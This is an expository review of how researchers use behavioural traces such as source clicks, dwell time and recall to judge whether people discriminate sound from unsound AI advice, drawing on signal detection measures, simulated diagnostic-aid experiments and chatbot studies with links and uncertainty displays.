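# Behavioural traces of independent judgment in AI-assisted reasoning

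## What a process trace is and what it would have to predict

A process trace is a record of what a person does while reaching a judgment. Psychologists have collected such records for decades from people choosing between gambles or between houses. Researchers who study work with AI systems now collect them from people deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer or a program's diagnosis. These researchers often treat a rich trace as a sign that the person judged independently, but it is unclear whether that sign is reliable.

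Suppose two officials in a small town ask a chatbot whether to repair or replace an old bridge. Both receive the same argument for replacement, with links to three sources. One official opens all three, spends six minutes on them and accepts the argument. The other accepts it after ten seconds. The log records the three page openings, their order and length, and the two acceptances. Nobody can tell from it whether the argument was good, whether the slower official compared the claims with the sources or merely scrolled, or whether the quicker one is a structural engineer who worked through the same reports last year. Most importantly, the log records only what the officials did, so it can't show whether either would have rejected the argument if it had been bad.

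### Five kinds of trace

The three page openings are verification actions, which are recorded steps that could reveal an error in the AI's output. Reading a gauge or running code would also count. Opening a source that has no bearing on the error would not, because the reader could not find the error there.

Dwell time is how long a page, answer or piece of evidence stays in front of a person before the next action. The interface may determine part of it. *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on chatbots that ask clarifying questions, locked the confirmation button for 20 seconds, so no participant could record a shorter review.

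A think-aloud protocol is a transcript of what people say when a researcher asks them to voice their thoughts during a task. In the classic version, the researcher does not ask for explanations, but practice varies. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) asked people after each task to explain what the AI agent had done and why, and counted the relevant segments in their replies as a proxy for depth of understanding.

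Edits are the changes a person makes to an AI-written draft. They are easy to count but harder to interpret, because an edit may remove an error, add one, or change only the punctuation.

The last kind of trace comes from cognitive forcing functions, which are interface steps that make a person think before accepting advice, for example by requiring them to answer first or to wait. The trace is whatever the person does at that step, such as the answer they type before the advice appears.

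In *Process-tracing methods in decision making*, Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Johnson and colleagues (2017) define process-tracing data as "time-dependent, predecisional observations". They describe all the methods they survey, from verbal reports to brain imaging, as measuring proxies for mental processes that nobody can observe. They also warn that the methods can distort behaviour, since people may act differently in front of a camera or microphone, and the format of the information can change how they search it. They say the degree of distortion is not well understood for most of the methods. The warning is especially relevant to thinking aloud and to forcing functions, because the researcher has deliberately added something to the task.

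### Why researchers want them

Process traces are worth studying partly because the final judgment is often unavailable or hard to score. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how experiments measure people's use of AI advice, points out that the output of generative AI often has no fixed right answer to score against. In other cases the right answer exists but comes late. An employer who follows an AI ranking of job applicants may learn after a year how the person hired turned out, and will probably never learn about the ones turned away.

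Even an outcome that is known quickly and with certainty doesn't show how the person reached it. *The role of process data* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard, 2011) points out that, in decision research generally, a single choice can fit several theories of how people choose. It adds that traces can help to separate these theories if the researcher starts with explicit hypotheses about the process and checks one kind of trace against another. In the bridge case, a correct acceptance fits careful checking, prior knowledge and plain deference equally well.

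Process traces also have a practical appeal because they are available while the work is still going on. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) suggests using interaction logs to detect misplaced acceptance in real time, when a warning might still help.

### Effort, engagement and discrimination

A trace can be evidence of effort, engagement or discrimination, and treating these as one thing causes much confusion. Effort is the time, clicks and words a person puts in. Engagement is attention to the content of the AI's output. Discrimination is the ability to tell sound output from unsound, and a researcher can measure it only by giving people both kinds.

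Dwell time, engagement and the ability to tell sound claims from unsound ones can easily occur without one another. A source left open in a browser tab while its reader answers email adds to dwell time without any engagement. A person may study a subtly fallacious argument closely, ask good questions about it and still be convinced by it. The structural engineer can tell a sound claim from an unsound one in ten seconds.

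Researchers mostly know this, and some build it into their measures. *Is That Clear?* records review time and source openings as engagement, and measures acceptance and critical evaluation separately. But it is easy to read too much into activity. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that people tried more prompts about an AI plan's assumptions than the interface required, and took this to suggest active engagement. That seems fair as a claim about engagement, but it gives no reason to expect that the same people would catch a bad plan.

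*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which covers 250,000 conversations, sorts users' responses to AI output on a scale from direct use through understanding and adaptation to critique and rejection. The critical end of this scale is not always better, because if the output was right, using it directly was a good decision and rejecting it was a mistake. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), on how people oversee AI agents, adds that a long back-and-forth may consist of automatic requests for corrections, while an exchange that looks shallow may mean that the user specified the task efficiently. It therefore records several signals at once, including task outcomes.

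### Two rates, and what they give

Discrimination is measured with two numbers, H and F, where H is the share of sound output that a person accepts and F is the share of unsound output they accept. F is therefore the rate of overreliance (accepting unsound output), and 1 − H is the rate of underreliance (rejecting sound output).

Signal detection theory, which grew up around the problem of picking out a faint signal from noise, combines the two rates into a measure of discrimination, d′ (read "d-prime"), and a measure of response tendency, c:

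d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The conversion stretches the scale near its ends, so going from 0.90 to 0.95 changes z nearly three times as much as going from 0.50 to 0.55.

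The formulas assume that each piece of output gives the reader some impression of how sound it is. These impressions vary, but sound output makes a better one on average. The distance between the average impressions of sound and unsound output is d′, measured in standard deviations, which are assumed to be the same for both. The reader accepts any output whose impression is above some cutoff, and c gives the position of that cutoff. A negative c means the reader leans towards accepting output whatever its quality, and a positive c means the reader leans towards rejecting it. Someone who accepts 90% of both sound and unsound output has a d′ of zero, as does someone who accepts 10% of both.

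Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied this method to detecting inaccurate and unfair AI output. In a small test, a participant may accept all ten sound answers, which gives H = 1, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of accepted answers and 1 to the total, which here gives 10.5/11, or about 0.95. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used this correction when measuring how well people spot AI teammates.

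A reviewer might accept 90% of sound output and 60% of unsound output, then 78% and 40% after the employer introduces a checklist.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| H, sound output accepted | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| F, unsound output accepted (overreliance) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 − H, sound output rejected (underreliance) | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| d′, discrimination | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| c, response tendency | −0.77 | −0.26 |
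| Accuracy when 50% of output is sound | 65% | 69% |
| Accuracy when 80% of output is sound | 80% | about 74% |

The checklist has only made the reviewer stricter about accepting the AI's output, not better at telling good output from bad. Overreliance has fallen by a third, but underreliance has more than doubled, so a study that measured only overreliance would wrongly report a success. The effect on accuracy depends on how much of the AI's output is sound. If more than 62.5% is sound, the checklist makes the reviewer wrong more often, and if less is, it makes the reviewer wrong less often.

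The change might still be worthwhile, though it is not an improvement in judgment. If 80 of every 100 items are sound, the reviewer now wrongly rejects between nine and ten more sound items and wrongly accepts four fewer unsound ones. That is worthwhile if accepting an unsound item does more than about two and a half times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, which may well be true in medicine.

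People can also be too slow to accept an AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets and examined cases where the person and the AI had first disagreed. People adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43, which means people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a c of about +0.63, which means they were reluctant to change their minds. They were too reluctant, given that the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

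The value of H depends on whether it is calculated over all items or only over disagreements. A reviewer who already holds the right view on eight of ten sound items, and takes the AI's advice on one of the other two, has an H of 0.90 over all ten and 0.50 over the two where they disagreed with the AI. Neither figure is the true one, but nobody should compare one study's H over all items with another's H over disagreements.

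Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also separate tendency from discrimination, using payoff. They calculate two scores. The first is the best score available to someone who chooses perfectly between their own answer and the AI's. The second is the best score available to someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real participant did, but on the right occasions. The difference between these scores is the loss from relying too much or too little. The difference between the second score and the participant's actual score is the loss from poor discrimination. An advantage over d′ is that mistakes count for little when either answer was about equally likely to be right.

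### How often studies measure both errors

All of this requires data on both sound and unsound output, and the published data are incomplete. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, selected from 729 search results. Thirteen of the 22 report overreliance. Eight of those thirteen also report underreliance, and none of the other studies do. The reviewers conclude that the field has somewhat overlooked underreliance.

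That count misses some studies that cover both kinds of error. Nine of the 22 report another pair of measures, which the review calls relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The first is how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and the second is how often people who started out right kept their answer despite incorrect advice. On a task with two possible answers, these are H and 1 − F, restricted to disagreements. One study reports both pairs, so 16 of the 22 cover both kinds of error with at least one pair.

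But these studies were selected because they made this sort of measurement. Raees and Papangelis excluded several others because they recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switches towards it, none of which can separate a better judge from a more compliant one. The definitions of overreliance and underreliance listed in the review also pose a problem, because both divide by all initial disagreements, including those where that particular error was impossible. The resulting rates will change when the AI becomes more accurate, even if people behave no differently.

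The review also found that experimenters introduce methods for making people engage with AI advice but barely measure how people engage with those methods. So a study can have respectable outcome measures but no trace to compare them with. Open-ended output often has no fixed right answer, so experimenters usually insert a seeded error, a mistake whose location they know.

### Three grades of evidence

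A trace counts as a sign of judgment only if it predicts discrimination, and the evidence that it does comes in three levels of strength.

The weakest prediction is that people who show more of the trace judge better than people who show less. Such links can be faint. In *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), a study of students using AI code completion, the number of times a student ran the code had the strongest positive correlation with task performance of any trace examined, at a modest 0.26. Task performance is also not quite the same as discrimination. Even a strong correlation could arise because knowledgeable or conscientious people both check more and judge better, without the checking improving their judgment.

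A comparison within the same person removes that worry. It can show selective checking, which means checking more when the AI is wrong than when it is right. A person who opens sources at the same rate either way may be diligent, but that checking doesn't indicate which answers to distrust. Question difficulty could also produce selective checking, since AI systems may err more on hard questions and people may slow down on them whatever the AI's answer. Or a reader may already suspect a mistake and open the source to confirm it. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to flag risky acceptances, because checking can predict whether a reader catches a mistake without being the cause. It does matter a great deal to a designer who plans to make everyone open the sources.

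Only an experiment can serve that purpose. Researchers randomly assign people to either a control group or an interface that raises the trace, by requiring them to open a source or wait, and then compare discrimination between the groups. The comparison has to include both H and F, because an interface that makes people check more may also make them more wary of everything, and their results would then look like those of the reviewer with the checklist. Opening a source because the software requires it is also not necessarily the same act as choosing to open one out of doubt. An experiment might therefore find no benefit from compulsory checking even if voluntary checking is a good sign of judgment.

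## Cross-checking an automated diagnosis in a simulated life-support system

Researchers learn little from counting a person's checks unless they know which checks could have revealed the error. Nobody can list all of these for a chatbot's argument about a bridge, but Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) could for the task they used. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, they asked engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system with the help of a program that diagnosed faults. They worked out beforehand which gauges a person had to read to confirm or refute each diagnosis. The program was much simpler than a chatbot, and the experimenters decided when it would be wrong. But the list of necessary readings let them tell whether a check was complete, which researchers in many later studies cannot do.

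### The simulation

The simulated system maintains the air in a remote space capsule. Its five subsystems automatically control oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity until something breaks. Nine faults can occur, all in the oxygen or nitrogen supply, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor. When one occurs, an alarm turns red and the aid displays a diagnosis. The student can accept it or send a different repair order. A repair takes 60 seconds, and after a wrong order the alarm stays red.

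Students had to click to see a tank level, a flow rate or a graph of a subsystem's recent history, and the reading disappeared after ten seconds, so the log contains every reading a student opened. For most faults, two to four readings were enough to test the diagnosis. The hardest faults required two readings and two deliberate interventions in the system, because the readings alone fitted two diagnoses. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute, which took time and attention away from checking.

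Manzey and colleagues measured checking in several ways. The most important measure is the share of necessary readings a student opened between the alarm and the first repair order. For the hardest faults, it also counts the interventions. A looser version covers all useful readings, including those that weren't necessary. Verification time is the time from the alarm to the first repair order. Time per reading, a form of dwell time, is the average time a student spent on each reading they opened.

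### When the aid was wrong

The first experiment had 56 students in four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid throughout. The second group's aid gave only a diagnosis, the third group's also listed the actions to take, and the fourth group's carried out those actions once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. All the students had trained for a whole session and passed a test on the faults. The experimenters told those with an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row over about two hours, followed by a nineteenth that the experimenters had deliberately made wrong.

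Until then the students had checked thoroughly. They opened 93.5% of the necessary readings on average, and this share did not fall as the session went on. Over time they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, which Manzey and colleagues interpret as learning to check efficiently. Checking was slightly less complete for the hardest faults (91.1%) than for the simplest (97.6%), mainly because students with the most automated aid tended to skip the interventions.

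Yet 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis. The fault was not especially hard, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed it correctly. Over all 19 faults, students with an aid still made fewer wrong diagnoses, a little over 0.4 each compared with roughly 1.7 for students without one. They got almost none of the ordinary faults wrong, while students without an aid got about 9% of them wrong.

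Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every necessary reading, so unopened readings cannot explain most of the errors. The share of necessary readings opened did not differ significantly between the students who followed the diagnosis and the 24 who caught it, though with so few people a modest difference could have gone undetected. Anyone who had only the list of opened gauges would have classed those 11 students as careful checkers, which they were by the standard of the task analysis.

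Total time was not a much better guide. On ordinary faults, students with the most automated aid ordered the right repair after about 21 seconds, compared with 28 in the other two aided groups. But they were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Five of them did, compared with six and seven in the other two groups.

Students who caught the error and students who missed it spent the same time on each reading while the aid was right. On the trial where it was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down, while the others kept to their usual pace. A general difference in pace between the students cannot explain this change. The students who caught the error also did not habitually distrust the aid. The aided groups sent the right repair order first for nearly all the ordinary faults, so they must have accepted nearly all of the aid's correct diagnoses.

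It is less clear whether slowing down helped anyone find the error. A student who notices that a flow rate is far too low will naturally stop and look again, and in that case the student slows down after finding the error. Students who rejected the diagnosis also had to work out the right one before they sent a repair order, which probably added to their time per reading. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that looking longer at every gauge would have helped the other 18.

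The pace is of limited use even as a warning sign. The 42 students received 756 correct diagnoses in total and accepted nearly all of them at their usual pace. They made the 18 mistaken acceptances at that pace too, so a supervisor could not have found them by looking for hurried ones. Slowing is more useful as a clue about the diagnosis itself. If several people slow down on an item that others accept at their normal speed, someone should probably recheck it.

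### Asking people what they had seen

The steady pace of the students who missed the error suggested that some of them had opened the gauges without taking in the readings. Manzey and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 88 students, all using the most automated aid. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected it. The student was then asked which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened and how the critical readings related to one another. The experimenters compared these answers with the log to test whether students had checked attentively, which they could not determine from the log alone.

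Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other five had opened everything, but four could not correctly report what they had opened. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall how two critical readings related to each other. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it anyway.

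Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four had gaps in their recall. Excluding the six students who had skipped readings, four of the eight with faulty recall followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with only one of the 74 with good recall. Recall separates students who caught the error from those who followed the wrong diagnosis far better than the share of readings opened did in the first experiment.

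Catching the error may have caused some of that difference, because a reading that contradicts the aid is surprising and people remember surprises. The three students who remembered a standard flow may also have reconstructed the figure from the diagnosis they had just accepted. Manzey and colleagues doubt that confirmation bias (a tendency to read evidence as supporting what one already believes) explains such errors, because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. That argument is not entirely convincing, since even a well-trained person can glance at a clear figure and see the one they expected. All three students misremembered the flow in the direction that suited the aid, which expectation explains at least as well as inattention does.

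The experimenters recorded clicks, not eye movements, so a student may also have opened a gauge and then glanced at the carbon dioxide level instead. Whether the student missed the reading or saw it hardly matters to anyone using the log as a sign of judgment, because in both cases the log records a complete check and the student has not used the evidence.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier conference paper, reports these results from the same 88 students, so it is not an independent replication.

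### Three routes to the same mistake

Manzey and colleagues conclude that people can follow a wrong diagnosis in three ways. They may check incompletely and never open the reading that would expose the error. They may know that the gauges contradict the diagnosis but trust the aid more. Or they may look at the reading without taking it in, which Manzey and colleagues compare to inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is elsewhere.

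A list of the readings a student opened can show only incomplete checking. A student who notices a low nitrogen flow but discounts it can leave the same list as one who opens the reading without registering it, and the recall questions were needed to tell them apart. These failures would also need different remedies. A prompt to open a missed gauge could help a student who skipped it, but not one who opened it without registering the figure. A student who trusts the aid over the gauges needs a reason to trust it less.

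Discounting seems to have been rare, with one clear case among the 11 errors in the second experiment. The first experiment had no recall questions, so nobody knows how many of the 11 students who had opened everything in that experiment were discounting the information and how many were inattentive. Their unchanged pace makes inattention more likely, but a student who had firmly decided to trust the aid might not have slowed down either.

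### An earlier experiment in which checking did predict

Results for checking were much more favourable in an earlier experiment from the same institute. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) analysed 23 students who used an older version of the simulation. The aid diagnosed 11 faults correctly, failed to raise the alarm for two, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last. 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, and about four fifths of those had not opened all the readings they needed to check it.

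| | 2008 experiment | 2012, first experiment | 2012, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with an aid | 23 | 42 | 88 |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 74% | 43% (18) | 12.5% (11) |
| Of these, had skipped necessary readings | about 80% | 39% (7) | 55% (6) |
| Of these, had opened every necessary reading | about 20% | 61% (11) | 45% (5) |

In the 2008 experiment, how much students had checked the aid earlier also predicted who would catch its error. On the first nine faults, all of which the aid diagnosed correctly, students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who missed it.

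The most likely reason for the difference is that the students in 2008 checked much less. They opened 60% of the relevant readings on average, which left plenty of room for careful and careless students to differ. In 2012 nearly all participants opened nearly all the relevant readings, so this behaviour could not distinguish good judges from bad ones. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because only the 2012 paper distinguishes useful readings from necessary ones, but the gap is large. The results are compatible if opening the right readings is usually necessary for catching an error but not sufficient. Skipping a reading is then fairly good evidence that a person could not have caught the error by checking, while opening all of them is much weaker evidence that they would have.

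Bahner and colleagues also counted how many readings students opened per minute while no alarm was on. Students whose aid had failed to raise some alarms during training opened about 19 a minute, compared with 14 for the others. The rate did not differ between students who caught the wrong diagnosis and those who followed it, but only six caught it, so this comparison is weak.

### Whether more checking prevented errors

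The second experiment in the 2012 paper comes closer to a test of cause and effect. The experimenters randomly assigned half of the 88 students to receive a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session as well as at the end. Two of these 44 students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before. When the aid was correct, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the other group. Their trust ratings slowly recovered as the aid gave more correct diagnoses, but their checking remained almost complete. Manzey and colleagues conclude that the continued checking made errors less likely.

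Their counts do not support this very well. They compared checking only among the students who had received 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one. They found extra checking in that half of the sample, but errors hardly differed, with two of 22 students following the wrong diagnosis after an early failure and three of 22 without one. Nearly all of the benefit came from the students who had received only five correct diagnoses, where none of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after an early failure and six of 22 did without one. An early failure may have worked mainly by making students pay more attention to the readings they opened, or by making them more suspicious of the aid. The paper does not report how often students in this experiment rejected correct diagnoses, so they may simply have become more reluctant to accept any diagnosis.

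### How far the findings reach

There is little data on people looking at information without taking it in. The recall questions identified this in four people, and the slowing in the first experiment comes from one failed trial for each of 42 students. One wrong diagnosis per person is also too few to measure how well anyone tells correct diagnoses from wrong ones. A student who caught it may have had good judgment or just been alert at that moment, and by a second wrong diagnosis the student would have been more suspicious.

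The participants were students with a few hours of training, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that real habits of reliance develop over months or years. Experience might not remove the problem, though. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier research and found that both experts and novices follow faulty decision aids, and that people neglect to monitor automation when other tasks compete for their attention, as the carbon dioxide records and the icon did here. People with nothing else to do might take in more of the information they open.

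The evidence in the simulation was also unusually clear, because the readings contradicted the wrong diagnosis and the students had learned what each reading meant. A person who checks an AI's claim against a written source often has to decide whether the source contradicts the claim. They may slow down because the text is difficult, and they may remember a passage perfectly and still misjudge what it implies. Time per reading and recall would therefore both be harder to interpret than in the simulation.

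## Opening the sources behind a chatbot's answer

A chatbot that links to its sources gives readers something to check its answer against, much as the life-support simulation gave the students gauges. A web page is less dependable than a gauge because it may be wrong, irrelevant, or so long that readers miss the sentence that matters. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) recorded when people opened such links and compared the answers they gave in those cases with the answers they gave when they opened none.

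### An experiment with links

The 308 participants, all adults in the United States, each answered eight questions with the help of a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, a search engine built on a language model, so that they could control what each answer contained. Half of the answers were right, half came with an explanation, and half came with three links. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, on randomly assigned questions. The researchers did not tell participants how often Theta was right or whether their own answers were correct.

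Each question had two possible answers. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers drew the questions from two children's books of surprising facts and kept only those that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. This is worse than chance, so most people's intuition pointed towards the wrong answer. The task was unusually hard because Theta's wrong answers therefore tended to sound more plausible than its right ones.

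Kim and colleagues asked participants not to search the web themselves, so the links were the participants' main source of outside evidence. The researchers obtained the links by asking Perplexity AI why Theta's answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The pages were nevertheless all real and relevant, and mostly accurate.

### Clicks and correct answers

Participants opened at least one source for 318 (26%) of the 1,232 answers that had links. Their final answer was correct in 60.1% of those cases, compared with 49.2% when they opened none. The table separates Theta's right and wrong answers and also includes answers without links. The last two columns are calculated from the pooled rates.

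| | Participant correct when Theta was right (H) | Participant correct when Theta was wrong (1 − F) | d′, discrimination | c, response tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a source | 81.7% | 37.0% | 0.57 | −0.62 |
| Had links but opened none | 74.8% | 24.2% | −0.03 | −0.68 |
| Had no links | 72.7% | 19.5% | −0.26 | −0.73 |

When participants had links and ignored them, they followed 74.8% of Theta's right answers and 75.8% of its wrong ones, so they could not tell them apart. When they opened a source, they followed more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, while their overall tendency to follow Theta hardly changed. We would expect this pattern if opening a source is a good sign of judgment, because people who had merely become warier would also have rejected more right answers.

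The improvement was modest, however. People opened a source in 154 cases where Theta was wrong, and in 97 of those they still followed its answer. Some may have skimmed the page without taking it in, like the students who opened every gauge and missed the fault. Others may have opened one of the three links and found nothing relevant, or understood the page but trusted Theta more.

Kim and colleagues tested only the overall difference of 11 percentage points, not the differences for right and wrong answers separately. The test also compared individual answers rather than participants, although each participant gave four answers. The difference was clearly significant, but it is probably less certain than the test suggests.

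Participants also spent longer on a question when they opened a source, averaging 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08 minutes when they didn't. Even if opening sources caused the whole difference in accuracy, each additional correct answer took about ten minutes of extra work, with an AI that was wrong half the time.

People could sometimes catch an error without opening a source. In its wrong answer about Brazil, Theta put the country's population at around 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million, which is about half, not two thirds. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. Participants followed 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, and the three questions may have differed in other ways, but several participants described noticing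 the one about Brazil. Someone who did the division in their head would have checked the answer properly without clicking on a source.

### Why clicking may not deserve the credit

This doesn't prove that opening a source helped, because participants chose when to do it. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. Another 45 opened one for all four of their answers with links, which accounts for 180 of the 318 cases in which a source was opened. Only 74 people opened sources for some answers and not for others, so the comparison is mostly between people who always check and people who never do. Those who always check may be more knowledgeable or conscientious, and might have done better even without links.

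Participants' answers to the four questions without links could help settle this. If the 45 regular checkers also did better on those, the sources would explain less of their advantage.

Doubt might also explain why some people check an answer and others don't. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (2026), Knor, Reiss and colleagues studied what makes people want to verify an answer from an AI search engine. They ran a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of an example to find out which ones influence people's choices. The 1,417 participants in Germany judged answers to questions about the 2024 European elections. The answers differed in topic, whether they were true, which sources they cited and whether they carried a disclaimer advising people to verify them.

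Neither the disclaimers nor the cited sources made participants significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. The answer's topic and truth had more influence, and participants were more likely to choose verification when they already doubted the answer's accuracy. These were stated choices, which people may not act on. Still, the results suggest that many people check an answer because they have already begun to reject it.

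If people open sources mainly when they disbelieve an answer, a study that looks only at wrong answers will be seriously distorted. Even if they learn nothing from the sources, they will reject wrong answers more often after opening one, and so will look like successful checkers. But they will also reject right answers more often. In Kim and colleagues' data, people accepted right answers more often after opening a source, so general doubt cannot fully explain their results. Either the sources helped, or the people who opened them were better at answering the questions.

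On a seven-point scale, participants who had opened a source rated Theta's justification for a wrong answer at 4.08, compared with 4.87 for those who hadn't. For right answers the difference was smaller, 5.04 against 5.29. Kim and colleagues point out that a poor justification may have prompted the click, or the source may have lowered the rating. The larger gap for wrong answers is a small clue that people found something in the sources that contradicted Theta. In free-form comments, 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when the sources contradicted it.

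The best evidence comes from the researchers' random choice of which answers had links. Because the choice was random, regular checkers saw just as many answers without links.

| What Theta's answer contained | Right answers followed (H) | Wrong answers followed (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
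| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Links helped people tell Theta's correct answers from its incorrect ones, with or without an explanation. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept Theta's answers, right or wrong. Across all answers, links raised accuracy from 46.1% to 52.1%.

Offering people accurate links therefore helps, at least on questions like these, but this does not show that opening the links is what helps. Some participants seem to have treated missing links as a warning, and 29 wrote that they had rejected answers for that reason. If the whole six-point gain came from the 26% of answers for which people opened a source, opening one must have raised accuracy by about 23 points on average, which is twice the difference between the answers with and without a click. The estimates are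 rough enough for chance to explain this mismatch. But the links may also have influenced people who never opened them, or the people who opened them may have been worse than average at these questions without help.

The result also depends on the quality of the links. Kim and colleagues note that commercial systems often make statements their sources don't support and sometimes invent the sources. They suspect that bad links could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. Knor and colleagues' finding about credible sources adds to that worry, since people who see a respected name may decide they don't need to check the source.

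### Checking more when the answer is wrong

Participants in Kim and colleagues' study opened sources for 26.6% of Theta's right answers and 25.0% of its wrong ones. These similar rates show no sign of selective checking, and the participants' clicks could not have been used to identify Theta's wrong answers.

People might check a chatbot's answers more selectively if it displayed an estimate of its own uncertainty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people, nearly all graduates and none with a medical job. Each answered eight hard medical questions with the help of AI answers, four of which were right and four wrong. They could open the links in the AI's answers or search Google in a panel on the same page.

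The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups of 48. A control group saw only the answer. Another group also saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, and a third saw individual words shaded by the model's uncertainty about each one. The last group saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. Villavicencio and colleagues call these scores relation-level uncertainty.

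Participants shown the diagram opened links for 20.4% of the chatbot's wrong answers and 11.8% of its right ones. They searched the web for 33.9% of wrong answers and 15.7% of right ones. Both differences were statistically significant. Villavicencio and colleagues report no significant difference of this kind in the control group or the group shown shaded words. The group shown a single score reported searching the web more often when the AI was wrong (51.2%) than when it was right (39.7%).

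The search figures are more convincing than the link figures. The two search percentages average to the overall rate of 24.7%. The two link percentages average about 16%, whereas the paper elsewhere gives a rate of 31.8% for the same group. The control group's click figures in the paper's table of results also appear higher for wrong answers, so the lack of a significant difference there does not mean that those participants checked wrong and right answers equally often.

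More selective checking did not make people more accurate. Participants with the diagram answered 64.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.7% in the control group, and none of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Agreement rates were also almost identical. People with the diagram accepted 82.0% of right answers and 51.9% of wrong ones, compared with 82.7% and 51.7% in the control group. These rates give a d′ of about 0.87 with the diagram and 0.90 in the control group.

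This complicates the view that selective checking is a sign of good judgment. One explanation is that the checks failed, since the questions were difficult and a layperson looking up a medical fact may find the right page and still misread it. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right.

People with the diagram also checked less overall. They opened fewer links than the control group and searched for 24.7% of answers instead of 34.2%. They searched for wrong answers about as often as the control group searched for answers overall. The reduction was mostly in searches for right answers, which rarely needed checking. This suggests the diagram spared people some unnecessary searches without affecting their accuracy. They can't have saved much time, because the groups did not differ significantly in how long they took.

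The pattern also may not reflect the reader's own judgment. If the diagram's uncertainty scores are informative, a reader who searches wherever they are high will check selectively, even without understanding the argument. That's a sensible way to use the tool, but it doesn't show that the reader could tell a sound argument from an unsound one, only that the scores were informative. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that some people used the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. One participant said there was no need to verify because the AI had summarised all the key information.

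### Checking as a habit

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found the same split as Kim and colleagues between people who always check and people who never do. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that gave wrong answers to three of them. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the addresses they visited. Of these participants, 82 visited at least one ordinary website for every question, and 63 visited none at all. Almost three quarters therefore did the same thing every time, as did about three quarters of the participants in Kim and colleagues' study.

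Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people visited a website. Their general trust in chatbots mattered much more, and those who trusted chatbots more visited websites less often. The researchers measured this trust after the task, so some of it may reflect what people had just found. Participants were also more likely to visit a website when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, but that belief led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

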